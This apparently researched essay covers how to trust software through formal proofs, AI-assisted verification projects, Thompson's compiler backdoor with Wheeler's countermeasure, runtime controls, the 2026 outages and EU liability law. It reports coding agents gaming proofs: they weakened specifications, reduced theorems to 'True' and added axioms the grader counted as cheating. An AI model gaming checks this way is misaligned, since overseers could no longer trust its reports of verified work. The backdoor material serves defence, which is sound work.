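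A passed test shows that a program gave the right answer for one input, under the conditions of the test. For date arithmetic, a computer can try every case in the calendar's 400-year cycle, so tests can show whether the code is correct. Most functions have far too many inputs for that. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

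Static analysis covers the whole program but checks only for suspicious patterns. The leap-day fault matches none of them, because the faulty lines are correct code for a slightly different rule.

A machine-checked proof can cover every input. It needs a specification, which states precisely in a formal language what the program must and must not do. Someone then writes a proof, in a language such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vero* that tests and review catch the failures people anticipate, while a proof rules out every kind of bug the specification captures.

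For the date repair, the specification could be a single rule. Adding months to day *d* must give day min(*d*, *L*) of the target month, where *L* is the number of days in that month. Twelve months after 29 February 2028, *L* is 28, so the answer must be 28 February. The faulty function returns 1 March, so no valid proof exists, and anyone who tries to write one in March 2026 will get stuck on this case almost two years before the leap day. A backdoor that changes the result only for one secret input would also block the proof, however unlikely a trial was to include that input.

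### A sorting function that sorts nothing

A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so proven code can still fail to do what its users need. Suppose a team asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that each number in the output must be no larger than the next. The agent writes a function that always returns an empty list. This meets the specification because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to be out of order. The proof takes a line or two, and the checker correctly accepts it.

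The team forgot to require the same numbers in the output as in the input. Requiring the same length would not be enough, because a function could return the right number of zeros. Nor would it be enough to require that the same values appear in both lists, since the function could then turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification needs to count copies. For every list *L* and every value *x*,

count(*x*, sort(*L*)) = count(*x*, *L*)

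Together with the rule about order, this leaves only one possible output for each input.

An ordinary test that sorts 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the empty list. It makes sense to test proved code too, because a proof covers all outputs but checks them only against what somebody remembered to specify, while a test compares one output with the complete right answer. Even the corrected specification doesn't limit how long sorting takes, and in most languages it wouldn't stop the function from also sending the list to an outside server.

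### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how a recipient could use proofs to run code from a complete stranger. Their method, proof-carrying code, has four steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which defines what the code may do and what will be true when it starts.
2. The supplier compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy and attaches the proof to the machine code.
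3. The recipient's computer works out from the machine code exactly what needs proving, and checks that the attached proof proves it.
4. If the proof is valid, the code runs with no further safety checks.

In one example, an operating system keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The seven-instruction sample program adds one to the data and skips the final write if the tag is zero. Working backwards from the last instruction, the recipient's computer derives the statement to prove, which is that both words are readable and the data word is writable whenever the tag isn't zero. This follows from the policy, and checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds. If an attacker deleted the instruction that skips the write, the statement would change to "the data word is always writable". The policy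 doesn't guarantee that, so the old proof would not prove the new statement.

Necula and Lee then tried the method on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and select network traffic for an application. Checking each proof took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the checker was about five pages of C. The approved filters ran roughly ten times faster than filters under a standard system that checked each operation during execution.

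Proof-carrying code is the clearest example of trusting code without trusting its author, because the recipient has to trust the checker and its own policy, but not the supplier. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* contrasts this with digital signatures, which depend on "personal authority", although even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously.

The method checks safety rather than full correctness, so a packet filter that rejected every packet would still satisfy the safety policy. Proofs were also hard to produce. A program with a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, and Necula and Lee had to write these by hand. They called this the main obstacle to automating proofs for general machine code. AI models can now do much of that work, and nobody has to trust them, because the checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it.

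### Verification with AI in 2025 and 2026

Before coding agents, people verified only a few exceptional programs. One was seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines of C, which *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes as the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof of correctness. Another was CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine-level instructions. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes their rarity to the need to write proofs by hand. It gives a whole lemma (an intermediate result) to Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, without prescribing how to write the proof. *RAIN* (2026) adds tools designed for Rocq, and its agent proved over 90% of the statements it tried in a project published after the underlying model's release.

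Ye and colleagues' benchmark, also called Vero, has 43 projects with 2,705 specifications, and agents get 90 minutes per project to write both the code and the proofs. This is harder than most earlier benchmarks, which covered single functions or supplied the code and required only proofs. GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. The number of completed projects is the better measure, because the code may violate any specification left unproved.

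The agents mostly failed where many proofs depended on the same underlying facts and the agents hadn't built a shared set of lemmas. For 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to meet, the grader rejected its work as cheating, which includes adding a convenient assumption as an axiom. Newer models would probably do better, and 90 minutes is very short compared with the time researchers have given agents on real systems.

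In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system modelled on Unix. They proved, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The proof covers the final machine code, including how several processor cores share memory and how the file system recovers from power failures.

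The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. Some occurred only when events coincided in ways that tests tend to miss. In one case, the kernel could lose track of a file's storage if one process deleted a file while another created and deleted one within the same brief interval.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert and a group of agents moved CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports directing agents through a whole stack, from application code and a compiler down to processor design. No person reviewed the proofs.

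| Project | Size | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, first verified version | 42,000 lines of Rocq | About three person-years over five years, without AI |
| CompCert4Lean | A port of 149,038 lines of Rocq | One expert for about six weeks |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of code, 1.6 million lines of Rocq | Two researchers over 102 days |
| Hickey's stack | Application code to processor | One researcher for five weeks |

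The first two rows make the gain look larger than it is, because a port starts from a finished design and proof. The xv6 project is better evidence that costs have fallen, because it started from nothing and used less than $3,000 of Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers. But the researchers also wrote about 160,000 words of prompts, and they had to supply most of the important abstractions because the agents were bad at inventing them.

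Proofs also have to be updated when the code changes. The xv6 proof applies to one exact sequence of bytes, so any edit to the source breaks part of it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times, and an agent typically took 35 minutes to re-prove an update. A team that ships several changes a day could work at that pace, though the slowest update took 12 hours. Checking the finished proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, compared with milliseconds for Necula and Lee's proofs, but a distributor could check it once for all users.

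### Whether machine-checked mathematics makes verified software cheaper

AI has recently produced much machine-checked mathematics, often in Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, many with formal proofs. Wang and colleagues expected this progress to help with software, and tested the idea by giving GPT-6-astra 24 hours to improve each of the Lean and Rocq versions of CompCert without breaking its proof. Programs compiled by the improved Lean version took 11.7% less time to run than those compiled by the original CompCert, while the improved Rocq version reduced running time by 2.3%. The model completed 106 candidate versions in Lean and 40 in Rocq.

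That evidence is encouraging but thin, because each figure comes from a single run and the two compilers already differed at the start. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's experience suggests that the language matters less than the agent's general ability. They did all their original work in Rocq, then had an agent port it to Lean, which halved the length of the proof and made checking about five times faster. When one of them switched the project to Lean, the other barely noticed any difference apart from the speed.

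*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of an earlier benchmark, warns that success in mathematics need not carry over to software proofs, which deal with running programs, explicit specifications and awkward side conditions. Mathematicians have also had decades to examine the short statement of a famous conjecture, but nobody has written a comparable specification for a company's payroll system. Progress in mathematics therefore probably makes software proofs easier to produce, but helps much less with writing the specification.

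### Who writes the specification

An agent can put the same misunderstanding into its code and its specification, just as it can with its own tests. It can also weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Early in the xv6 project, agents often did this, sometimes leaving a requirement that ruled out nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then put specifications and proofs in separate files, so that agents knew which files not to change. The final theorem also gave some protection, because it depends on the specifications of individual functions and can't be proved if they are too weak.

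The final theorem isn't protected in the same way, because nothing sits above it. For a time, the project's theorem about surviving crashes assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot. It therefore left out the actual problem, which was recovering whatever was on the disk when the power failed. An agent had recorded the flaw in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. The researchers found out only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

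Wang and colleagues had a similar problem on a larger scale. Their project had compiled without errors, but their first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had reduced to "True", which anyone can prove. Agents checking the translation against the original caught the problem before anyone built proofs on it, but a new program has no original to compare with.

Some of this checking can be automatic. In Vero, an agent can submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that several contradict each other. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed, but they can't expose a specification that is too easy to meet, like the one for sorting.

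People therefore still have to read the specification, which may not be short. The xv6 theorem about screen output depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus more than 21,000 lines that describe the processor, while the kernel has 6,657 lines. But only about 1,600 of those 4,627 lines describe what the system may do. Most of the others describe the machine, and other projects could reuse them.

### What the proof takes for granted

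The xv6 proof assumes that the processor behaves like an existing formal model of the RISC-V processor design. That model had a bug that let one core accidentally restore a memory mapping another core had just removed. The researchers found the bug because they couldn't complete a proof, but a bug that made proofs easier might have gone unnoticed.

They also ran 77 tests comparing their model of the whole machine with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model of the disk always handled requests in order, while the emulated disk sometimes didn't. They corrected the model and repaired the proofs, but testing was still necessary to check that the model used in the proofs matched the physical machine.

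The theorem also limits only what the system may print, and doesn't require it to print anything. A kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it, which is one reason to run the system as well. A theorem of this kind would not have ruled out Microsoft's outage, in which servers stopped responding. The xv6 proof also doesn't show that one program can't read another's data.

CompCert's theorem has a similar gap. It guarantees that whenever the compiler succeeds on a well-defined source program, the result does only what the source allows. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so it matters that CompCert4Lean passed all 139 applicable test programs. The theorem doesn't cover reading the source text or turning assembly instructions into a finished program. Lean's own compiler and an ordinary C compiler must also translate the verified compiler before anyone can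 run it, and the proof assumes that both do so correctly.

### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed what a malicious compiler could do. People often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the old version to build the new one, so information can survive in the compiler after it has disappeared from the source code.

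His harmless example is "\v", which stands for the vertical tab character. To add it, developers first have to write its numeric code, 11, into the compiler's source. After building that version, they can replace the 11 with "\v", because the new compiler already translates it correctly. Every later version will handle "\v" properly, although the number no longer appears in the source.

The attack works the same way:

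1. Thompson changes the compiler so that it recognises the source of the Unix login program and adds a second password that he knows. Anyone who reads the compiler's source could spot this.
2. He adds another change, which recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both changes into the result.
3. He builds this compiler once and installs it.
4. He deletes both changes from the source.

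From then on, anyone who builds the compiler from its clean source gets another corrupted compiler, and every login program it builds accepts Thompson's password. A reviewer could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong. Thompson warned that the same trick would work in other programs that handle code, and even in a processor's microcode, where it would be harder to find.

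Ken Thompson built a compiler that inserted a backdoor into programs it compiled, including new versions of itself, but it was never released. Wheeler reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and that its users noticed.

### Wheeler's reply

David A. Wheeler's method uses a second compiler to check the first. In the simplest case, there is a source *s* and a suspect compiler *A* that should be the result of compiling *s* with an earlier copy of itself. The tester chooses an unrelated compiler *T* and does the following:

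1. Compile *s* with *T*, and call the result *B*.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*.
3. Compare the result with *A*, bit by bit.

*A* and *B* normally contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if *A* has not been tampered with, both carry out the same source program, so they should produce identical output when they compile *s*. If *A* contains Thompson's changes and *B* doesn't, their outputs will differ.

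The test assumes that the compiler under test always gives the same output for the same input, and that *T* can compile *s*. It also assumes that neither *T* nor the computer running the test contains anything hidden that would affect the comparison. *T* can have other flaws, and could even be malicious towards other programs. To fool the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the tester can choose *T* after the attack.

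Wheeler proved that the method works under these assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that contained a deliberate attack. Others have since used it on GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building a whole system. Three Linux-based systems produced identical copies of Mes, but all of them used versions of GCC, so Wheeler thinks the result adds only limited confidence. The method is harder to apply to chips, because nobody has an easy way to check that two are identical.

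Passing the test means that the source accurately describes the compiler, so somebody can usefully review the source for harmful code, which the test doesn't rule out.

### The C compiler that Claude agents wrote

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports that 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler is about 100,000 lines of Rust, can build Linux for three kinds of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, called it a "competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*.

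Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, relied on tests instead of proofs. When the agents got stuck compiling Linux, he had GCC compile most of its files and the new compiler handle the rest. If the result failed, the agents could narrow down which files were responsible. GCC also handled an early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and supplied the assembler and linker for the demonstration. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini warns against treating a clean test run as proof that the work is finished, because it seldom is.

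A compiler affects every program it builds, so an agent that writes one is in the position Thompson described. Nobody has suggested that this compiler contains an attack, but passing 99% of a test suite is weak evidence against one, because a test suite wouldn't normally check whether a compiled login program accepts an extra password. CompCert's theorem would rule that out for the parts it covers, since the login program's source doesn't allow an extra password.

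The project may help defenders more than attackers. Wheeler's method needs compilers with little in common, and an agent team can now write a compiler for $20,000. The new compiler doesn't have to be very reliable, because an accidental bug in *T* would usually cause a false alarm rather than a false pass. The Claude compiler is less independent than it looks because of its reliance on GCC, and it couldn't check current versions of GCC, which are written in C++. A tester could ask for a compiler that avoids these problems.

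### Signatures, reproducible builds and provenance

Most users don't compile the date library themselves, so they also need to know that the package they download was built from the reviewed source. A digital signature shows that somebody with the project's key approved those exact bytes. It doesn't protect against an authorised maintainer like Jia Tan, and as Necula and Lee pointed out, people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

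A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source, tools and settings gets the same bytes. Developers have to remove anything that varies between runs, such as the time of the build. Independent people can then rebuild the package and compare their copy with the published one. Wheeler recommends this as a defence against attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, in which malware inserted a backdoor during the build and left the source clean.

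The comparison helps only if the people who repeat the build don't use the same corrupted tools. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps. Rebuilding one of those apps with a genuine copy would have produced different bytes, but two developers who both used the counterfeit could have got identical bytes and been falsely reassured by the match.

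Provenance is a verifiable record of who or what produced software, from which source and by which steps. It could also name the model that wrote a change, as the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" labels originally did. But attackers who control the build server that writes the record can make the server sign a false record. A reproducible build lets others check at least the part of the record that connects the package to its source.

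With all three in place, the payroll company could confirm that version 4.2.1 contains exactly the four lines the maintainer approved, but those lines would still include the mistake about 29 February.

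## Trusting the running system and those who answer for it

A payroll company can know exactly where version 4.2.1 came from and still run it without knowing about the fault on 29 February. Once the program is running, the company depends on limits on what the program may do, noticing a wrong payment, being able to stop the program, and somebody having a duty to repair the damage. The company can arrange the first three itself, whoever or whatever wrote the code, but the duty to repair comes mostly from contracts and the law.

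### Five controls on running code

A failure can be immediate, dormant, shared by many machines or deliberate, and it is often more than one of these. CrowdStrike's crash, for example, was immediate and shared by many machines.

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job needs. A payroll program has to send payment instructions, but the bank can refuse any that go to an account outside the staff list or push the monthly total far above the previous month's. These limits work before anyone has noticed a fault, and they restrict a backdoor as much as a mistake. But they can't stop harm that the permissions allow. They wouldn't catch a salary paid on the wrong day, because the recipient and amount are still correct. The XZ backdoor ran inside the program that lets people log in remotely, which needs broad permissions.

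A staged rollout limits how many machines a new fault can reach before someone notices it. The faults it catches depend on how many machines each stage includes and how long the stage lasts. If a fault affects only one machine in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual network card, a first stage of 1,000 machines has about a 10% chance of including one, while a stage of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Even a large stage will miss a fault that occurs only on a leap day, unless the stage includes that day. And if every machine in a stage belongs to the company's own staff and has the same network card, running the stage longer won't reveal a fault that occurs only with a different card.

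Someone also has to recognise the failure. If one machine in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day, a stage of 100,000 machines will have about 100 crashes, give or take ten. A fault that adds ten more could easily look like chance variation, unless the crash reports show that the extra ten share a cause. Counting crashes also won't reveal errors that don't crash the machine, such as a wrong renewal date.

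Monitoring continues after the rollout ends, so it can catch a dormant fault when it triggers. It can't make the fault trigger sooner, and it covers only what someone chose to measure. Most monitors track errors, heavy load and unusual network traffic. A program can give a wrong answer without causing any of these, so important results need a second calculation. A backdoor's author will also try to make its activity look normal.

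Remote disabling lets an operator or manufacturer switch off a program, or one of its functions, on machines elsewhere. This can be much faster than a repair, as when Moonwell's contributors cut the limits on the faulty market. But a machine that has crashed may not receive the command, and switching off payroll on the last day of the month also causes harm. Because the switch reaches every copy of the program, an attacker who gains control of it, or an automatic trigger that misfires, can stop them all at once.

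An expiry date makes code stop running, or lose some permissions, unless somebody renews it. This can keep a forgotten program from triggering a latent defect, but only if the date comes before the trigger. A two-year limit on the date library's March 2026 release would have ended days or weeks after the leap day. A one-year limit would have prompted a renewal in March 2027, which would have helped only if whoever renewed the code also reviewed it. Expiry can also cause the kind of failure it should prevent. In May 2019 an expired certificate disabled the add-ons of most Firefox users at once. Staggered dates and advance warnings reduce that risk, but a pacemaker should never stop because nobody renewed its software.

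| Control | Immediate | Dormant | Shared | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, however late | Limits damage per machine, not the number of machines | Limits the damage, unless the program needs broad permissions |
| Staged rollout | Catches most visible faults early | Misses most | Keeps numbers small if the fault appears early | Misses a backdoor that waits |
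| Monitoring | Catches visible symptoms | Catches visible symptoms once triggered | Catches visible symptoms, perhaps after many machines fail | Misses activity that looks normal |
| Remote disabling | Stops it if the machine still responds | Stops it once somebody notices | Stops it everywhere, as would a false alarm | Stops it if the attacker doesn't control the switch |
| Expiry dates | Misses | Removes old code before some faults trigger | Can cause a failure if all copies expire together | Closes an unused backdoor, unless somebody renews the code |

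No control in the table reliably catches a dormant fault before it triggers. Least privilege is the most broadly useful because it doesn't depend on recognising the fault, but somebody has to set the limits before knowing what will go wrong.

### Security fixes that can't wait

Staged rollout is harder to justify for an urgent security fix, because the machines that get it last stay open to attack longest. Attackers can also work backwards from the fix to find the flaw it repairs. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Google has found criminals using language models to do this.

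A simple calculation shows how long it makes sense to wait. Let *b* be the chance that a patch crashes every machine that installs it, and assume that a small first stage would reveal this. If the other machines wait *d* days, each avoids a crash with probability *b* but runs an extra risk of attack every day. Counting a break-in as no worse than a crash, the wait is worthwhile if attackers break into less than a share

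*b*/*d*

of the unpatched machines per day. With *b* at one in 200, a seven-day wait is worthwhile if the daily share is below one in 1,400. A one-hour wait is worthwhile up to 12% a day. So even a very urgent patch should usually go to a few machines first, if only for an hour, since an hour is enough to catch a crash like CrowdStrike's. If a break-in is ten times as bad as a crash, the thresholds are ten times lower.

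The number of fixes makes this harder. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). If each fix had a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance of this happening at least once would be 1.7% with 170 fixes and 13% with 1,400, not counting any added risk from shorter testing. Bank of America assigned about 4,000 people, a quarter of them contractors hired for the job, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, according to *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026).

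### What officials confirmed about the November 2026 outages

In November 2026 several news reports blamed outages at American banks and agencies on rushed patches for flaws that AI had found. Officials have confirmed only part of this.

The strongest case is the National Security Agency (NSA), which lost normal use of its internal classified network for three days. In a 17 November interview covered by Price and Claman (2026) in *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*, Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. He said some systems did not "come back up" as expected after patching. AI had recently helped to find a large set of PHP flaws, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. But Matishak (2026) reported on 18 November, in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified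 internal network*, that nobody yet knew whether AI or people had found the flaw involved in the NSA case.

Clayton also told Congress that advances in computing were speeding up patching and that people should expect some problems as a result. He and other officials said they had no sign of an attack (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). The administration planned to ask, but not require, companies to warn customers before big upgrades.

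The evidence about the banks is weaker. Three people familiar with private talks told the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed rushed fixes to flaws that AI had found. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified that report. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked botched patches to both the NSA and "banking outages", according to Forlini. Warner's office doesn't run the banks' systems, though it may well have heard this from the banks.

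JPMorgan Chase attributed its own outage to a software bug that affected internal hardware systems. Kitson (2026), in *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*, reports that the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, called it an "isolated incident", although his agency plans a thorough investigation. These statements neither confirm nor rule out a faulty patch.

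Executives and security specialists have made the broader claim that a flood of patches caused the whole run of outages, but they inferred this mainly from the number of patches and the pressure on staff, not from published records of the systems that failed. Nikesh Arora, who heads the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages. None of these officials or companies said that AI had written a faulty patch. The NSA outage is therefore evidence about the risks of patching, and only indirectly about AI-written code.

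Commentators also disagree about the lesson. Amit Shah, who heads an AI company, told Forlini that whoever approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it touches. This is again the problem of the uninformed approver, and better testing would help. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks the disruption is a necessary phase that will peak and then ease as companies repair their old software. That could happen, but only if people remove old flaws faster than new code adds them, which is far from certain when the amount of code is growing so fast.

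Operators could rush patches only for flaws that attackers already exploit and roll out the rest in stages. According to VulnCheck, a security company whose figures Kitson cites, attackers had exploited more than 1,300 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities publicly documented in 2026. However, that 1.3% share is low partly because of patching, and attackers can start exploiting a flaw overnight. For the most dangerous flaws, switching off the affected function for a day may give operators enough time to test the patch.

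### EU product liability law

If these controls fail, someone may still be legally required to pay for the damage. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, because software is "capable of causing damage through its execution". Source code by itself counts as information, not a product, so the law is similar to the argument about shipped code in focusing on the program people run rather than the text in the pull request.

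The Directive treats an update as a component of the product that receives it. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market, but not if it came from software or an update within their control, including another company's update that they authorised. They also can't use this defence if the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety, unless supplying or installing the update was beyond their control. They can therefore be liable for a missing update, although the Directive itself imposes no duty to issue updates.

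An injured person can claim from the product's manufacturer and from the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are also liable. If there is neither an importer nor a representative in the EU, a company that stores and dispatches the product is liable. A shop is liable only if no such business can be identified and the shop fails, within a month of being asked, to name one or its own supplier.

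The Directive wouldn't cover most of the harm from the date library. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or lost or corrupted data. The Directive excludes property used only for work and data used for work. A late salary or missed contract renewal is pure economic loss, which isn't covered. The library's volunteer maintainers are exempt because the Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds the library into a commercial product is liable for the library's defects.

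EU countries must put these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The Directive was originally meant to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December, the date given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A correction changed this to after 8 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Under the original wording, neither the old law nor the new one would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. Some countries may miss the deadline. In June, only about a third had published draft laws, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

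### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847, sets security duties that apply whether or not anyone is injured. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and it applies directly, without national laws to implement it.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, an early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. The duty also covers older products. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard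 explains that a vulnerability, however serious, doesn't have to be reported just because it exists.

Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities without delay during a support period, which is normally at least five years. They will also have to tell the maintainer of a third-party component about any vulnerability they find in it. Products on the market by that date are generally exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

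The Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects they aren't responsible for, and organisations that support such projects have lighter duties. A company that sells a product containing the date library therefore can't leave the library's security to the volunteers who work on it.

The changes made in 2026 didn't move these dates. In July, the Commission confirmed in guidance that manufacturers must keep reporting after they stop supporting a product. Since 2 August, a new provision has aligned the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. A separate proposal, still in the legislative process in September, would let companies report incidents under several EU laws through one channel.

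### A router that fails after 14 months

Suppose a family buys a new home router in March 2027 from a manufacturer based in the EU and plugs in a disk to store photographs. In June the manufacturer sends out an update that a coding agent wrote and an engineer approved. The new code numbers the router's log entries with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535. At about 154 entries a day, the counter resets in August 2028, 14 months after the release. The clean-up routine then treats every file on the disk as an old log and deletes them all. A staged rollout lasting several weeks would have ended too early to reveal the bug.

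The manufacturer is liable for the damage, even though an AI system wrote the code. Because it supplied the update, it can't defend itself by arguing that the router was sound when it was sold. It also can't exclude its liability to the family in the terms of sale. If the manufacturer had bought the router's software from another company, the family could claim from that company too. If the fault was in a volunteer's open-source library, only the manufacturer would be liable.

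The liability of the company that provides the coding agent is less clear. The Directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers of those systems, but the router contains only the agent's output, not the agent. The family would probably have to argue that the agent itself was a defective product and caused the loss, which is much harder than suing the router's manufacturer. The router's manufacturer may be able to recover some of its costs from the agent's provider, depending on their contract.

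The family has to prove that the router was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anybody was careless or find the faulty line of code. Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the update's history. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the router was defective. It must also presume this if the damage came from an "obvious malfunction" during ordinary use, and a router that erases a disk seems a good example. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family only has to show that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

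The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The defence would probably fail here, because a test that set the counter to 65,535 would have exposed the fault. If the manufacturer had sent out a fix in time and the family had carelessly failed to install it, a court could reduce the compensation.

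The family may not get much money. They can claim the cost of recovering the photographs, but if there is a free backup, they may have no material loss. If the photographs can't be recovered, most of the loss is sentimental, and compensation for that depends on national law. The family couldn't claim for client files on the same disk, because those were used for work. If the fault had overheated the router and started a fire, they could claim for the damage to their home.

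They have three years to start a claim, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the router was placed on the market, and an ordinary update doesn't restart that period. If the manufacturer had placed the router on the market in November 2026, the older directive would generally apply, unless the update had changed the router so substantially that it counted as a new product.

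The family gets less help from the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer might have to report the deletions as a severe incident, because they affect the router's ability to protect data. But the router went on the market before 11 December 2027, so the Act's duty to fix vulnerabilities wouldn't apply unless a later change was substantial. Even for a newer router, a counting mistake that nobody can exploit might not qualify as a vulnerability.

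### Whether liability prevents failures

For the family, liability is no substitute for controls on running code, because compensation comes after the photographs are gone. But the prospect of paying it can change what the manufacturer does before the release.

For example, the fault might cause €20 million of damage across all the manufacturer's customers, and a €50,000 test might reduce the chance of such a fault from 1% to 0.2%. If the manufacturer has to pay for all the damage, the test lowers its expected bill by €160,000 (0.8% of €20 million), which is more than the test costs. If customers bear the loss, the manufacturer's only benefit from the test is a lower risk of embarrassment. Liability therefore puts the cost on the company that decides whether to release the update and knows which devices will run it.

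This incentive is weaker when the manufacturer expects to pay for only part of the damage. If one customer in five claims, the expected saving falls to €32,000 and the test costs more than it saves. People are least likely to claim for small losses, such as a few hundred euros for data recovery. A company with only €2 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the test saves it at most about €16,000. The Directive excludes some losses, such as late salaries, so it gives the manufacturer no reason to test for faults that cause them.

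Liability also affects the agent's provider only indirectly, although the provider could prevent the same mistake for thousands of customers by improving one model. Manufacturers can ask the provider for a lower price or a promise to share the cost of claims, but a small firm has little bargaining power against a large AI company. Insurance could help cover claims that a small firm can't afford, and an insurer might insist on the test. But insurers would charge a lot to cover a fault that every router shares, or refuse to cover it.
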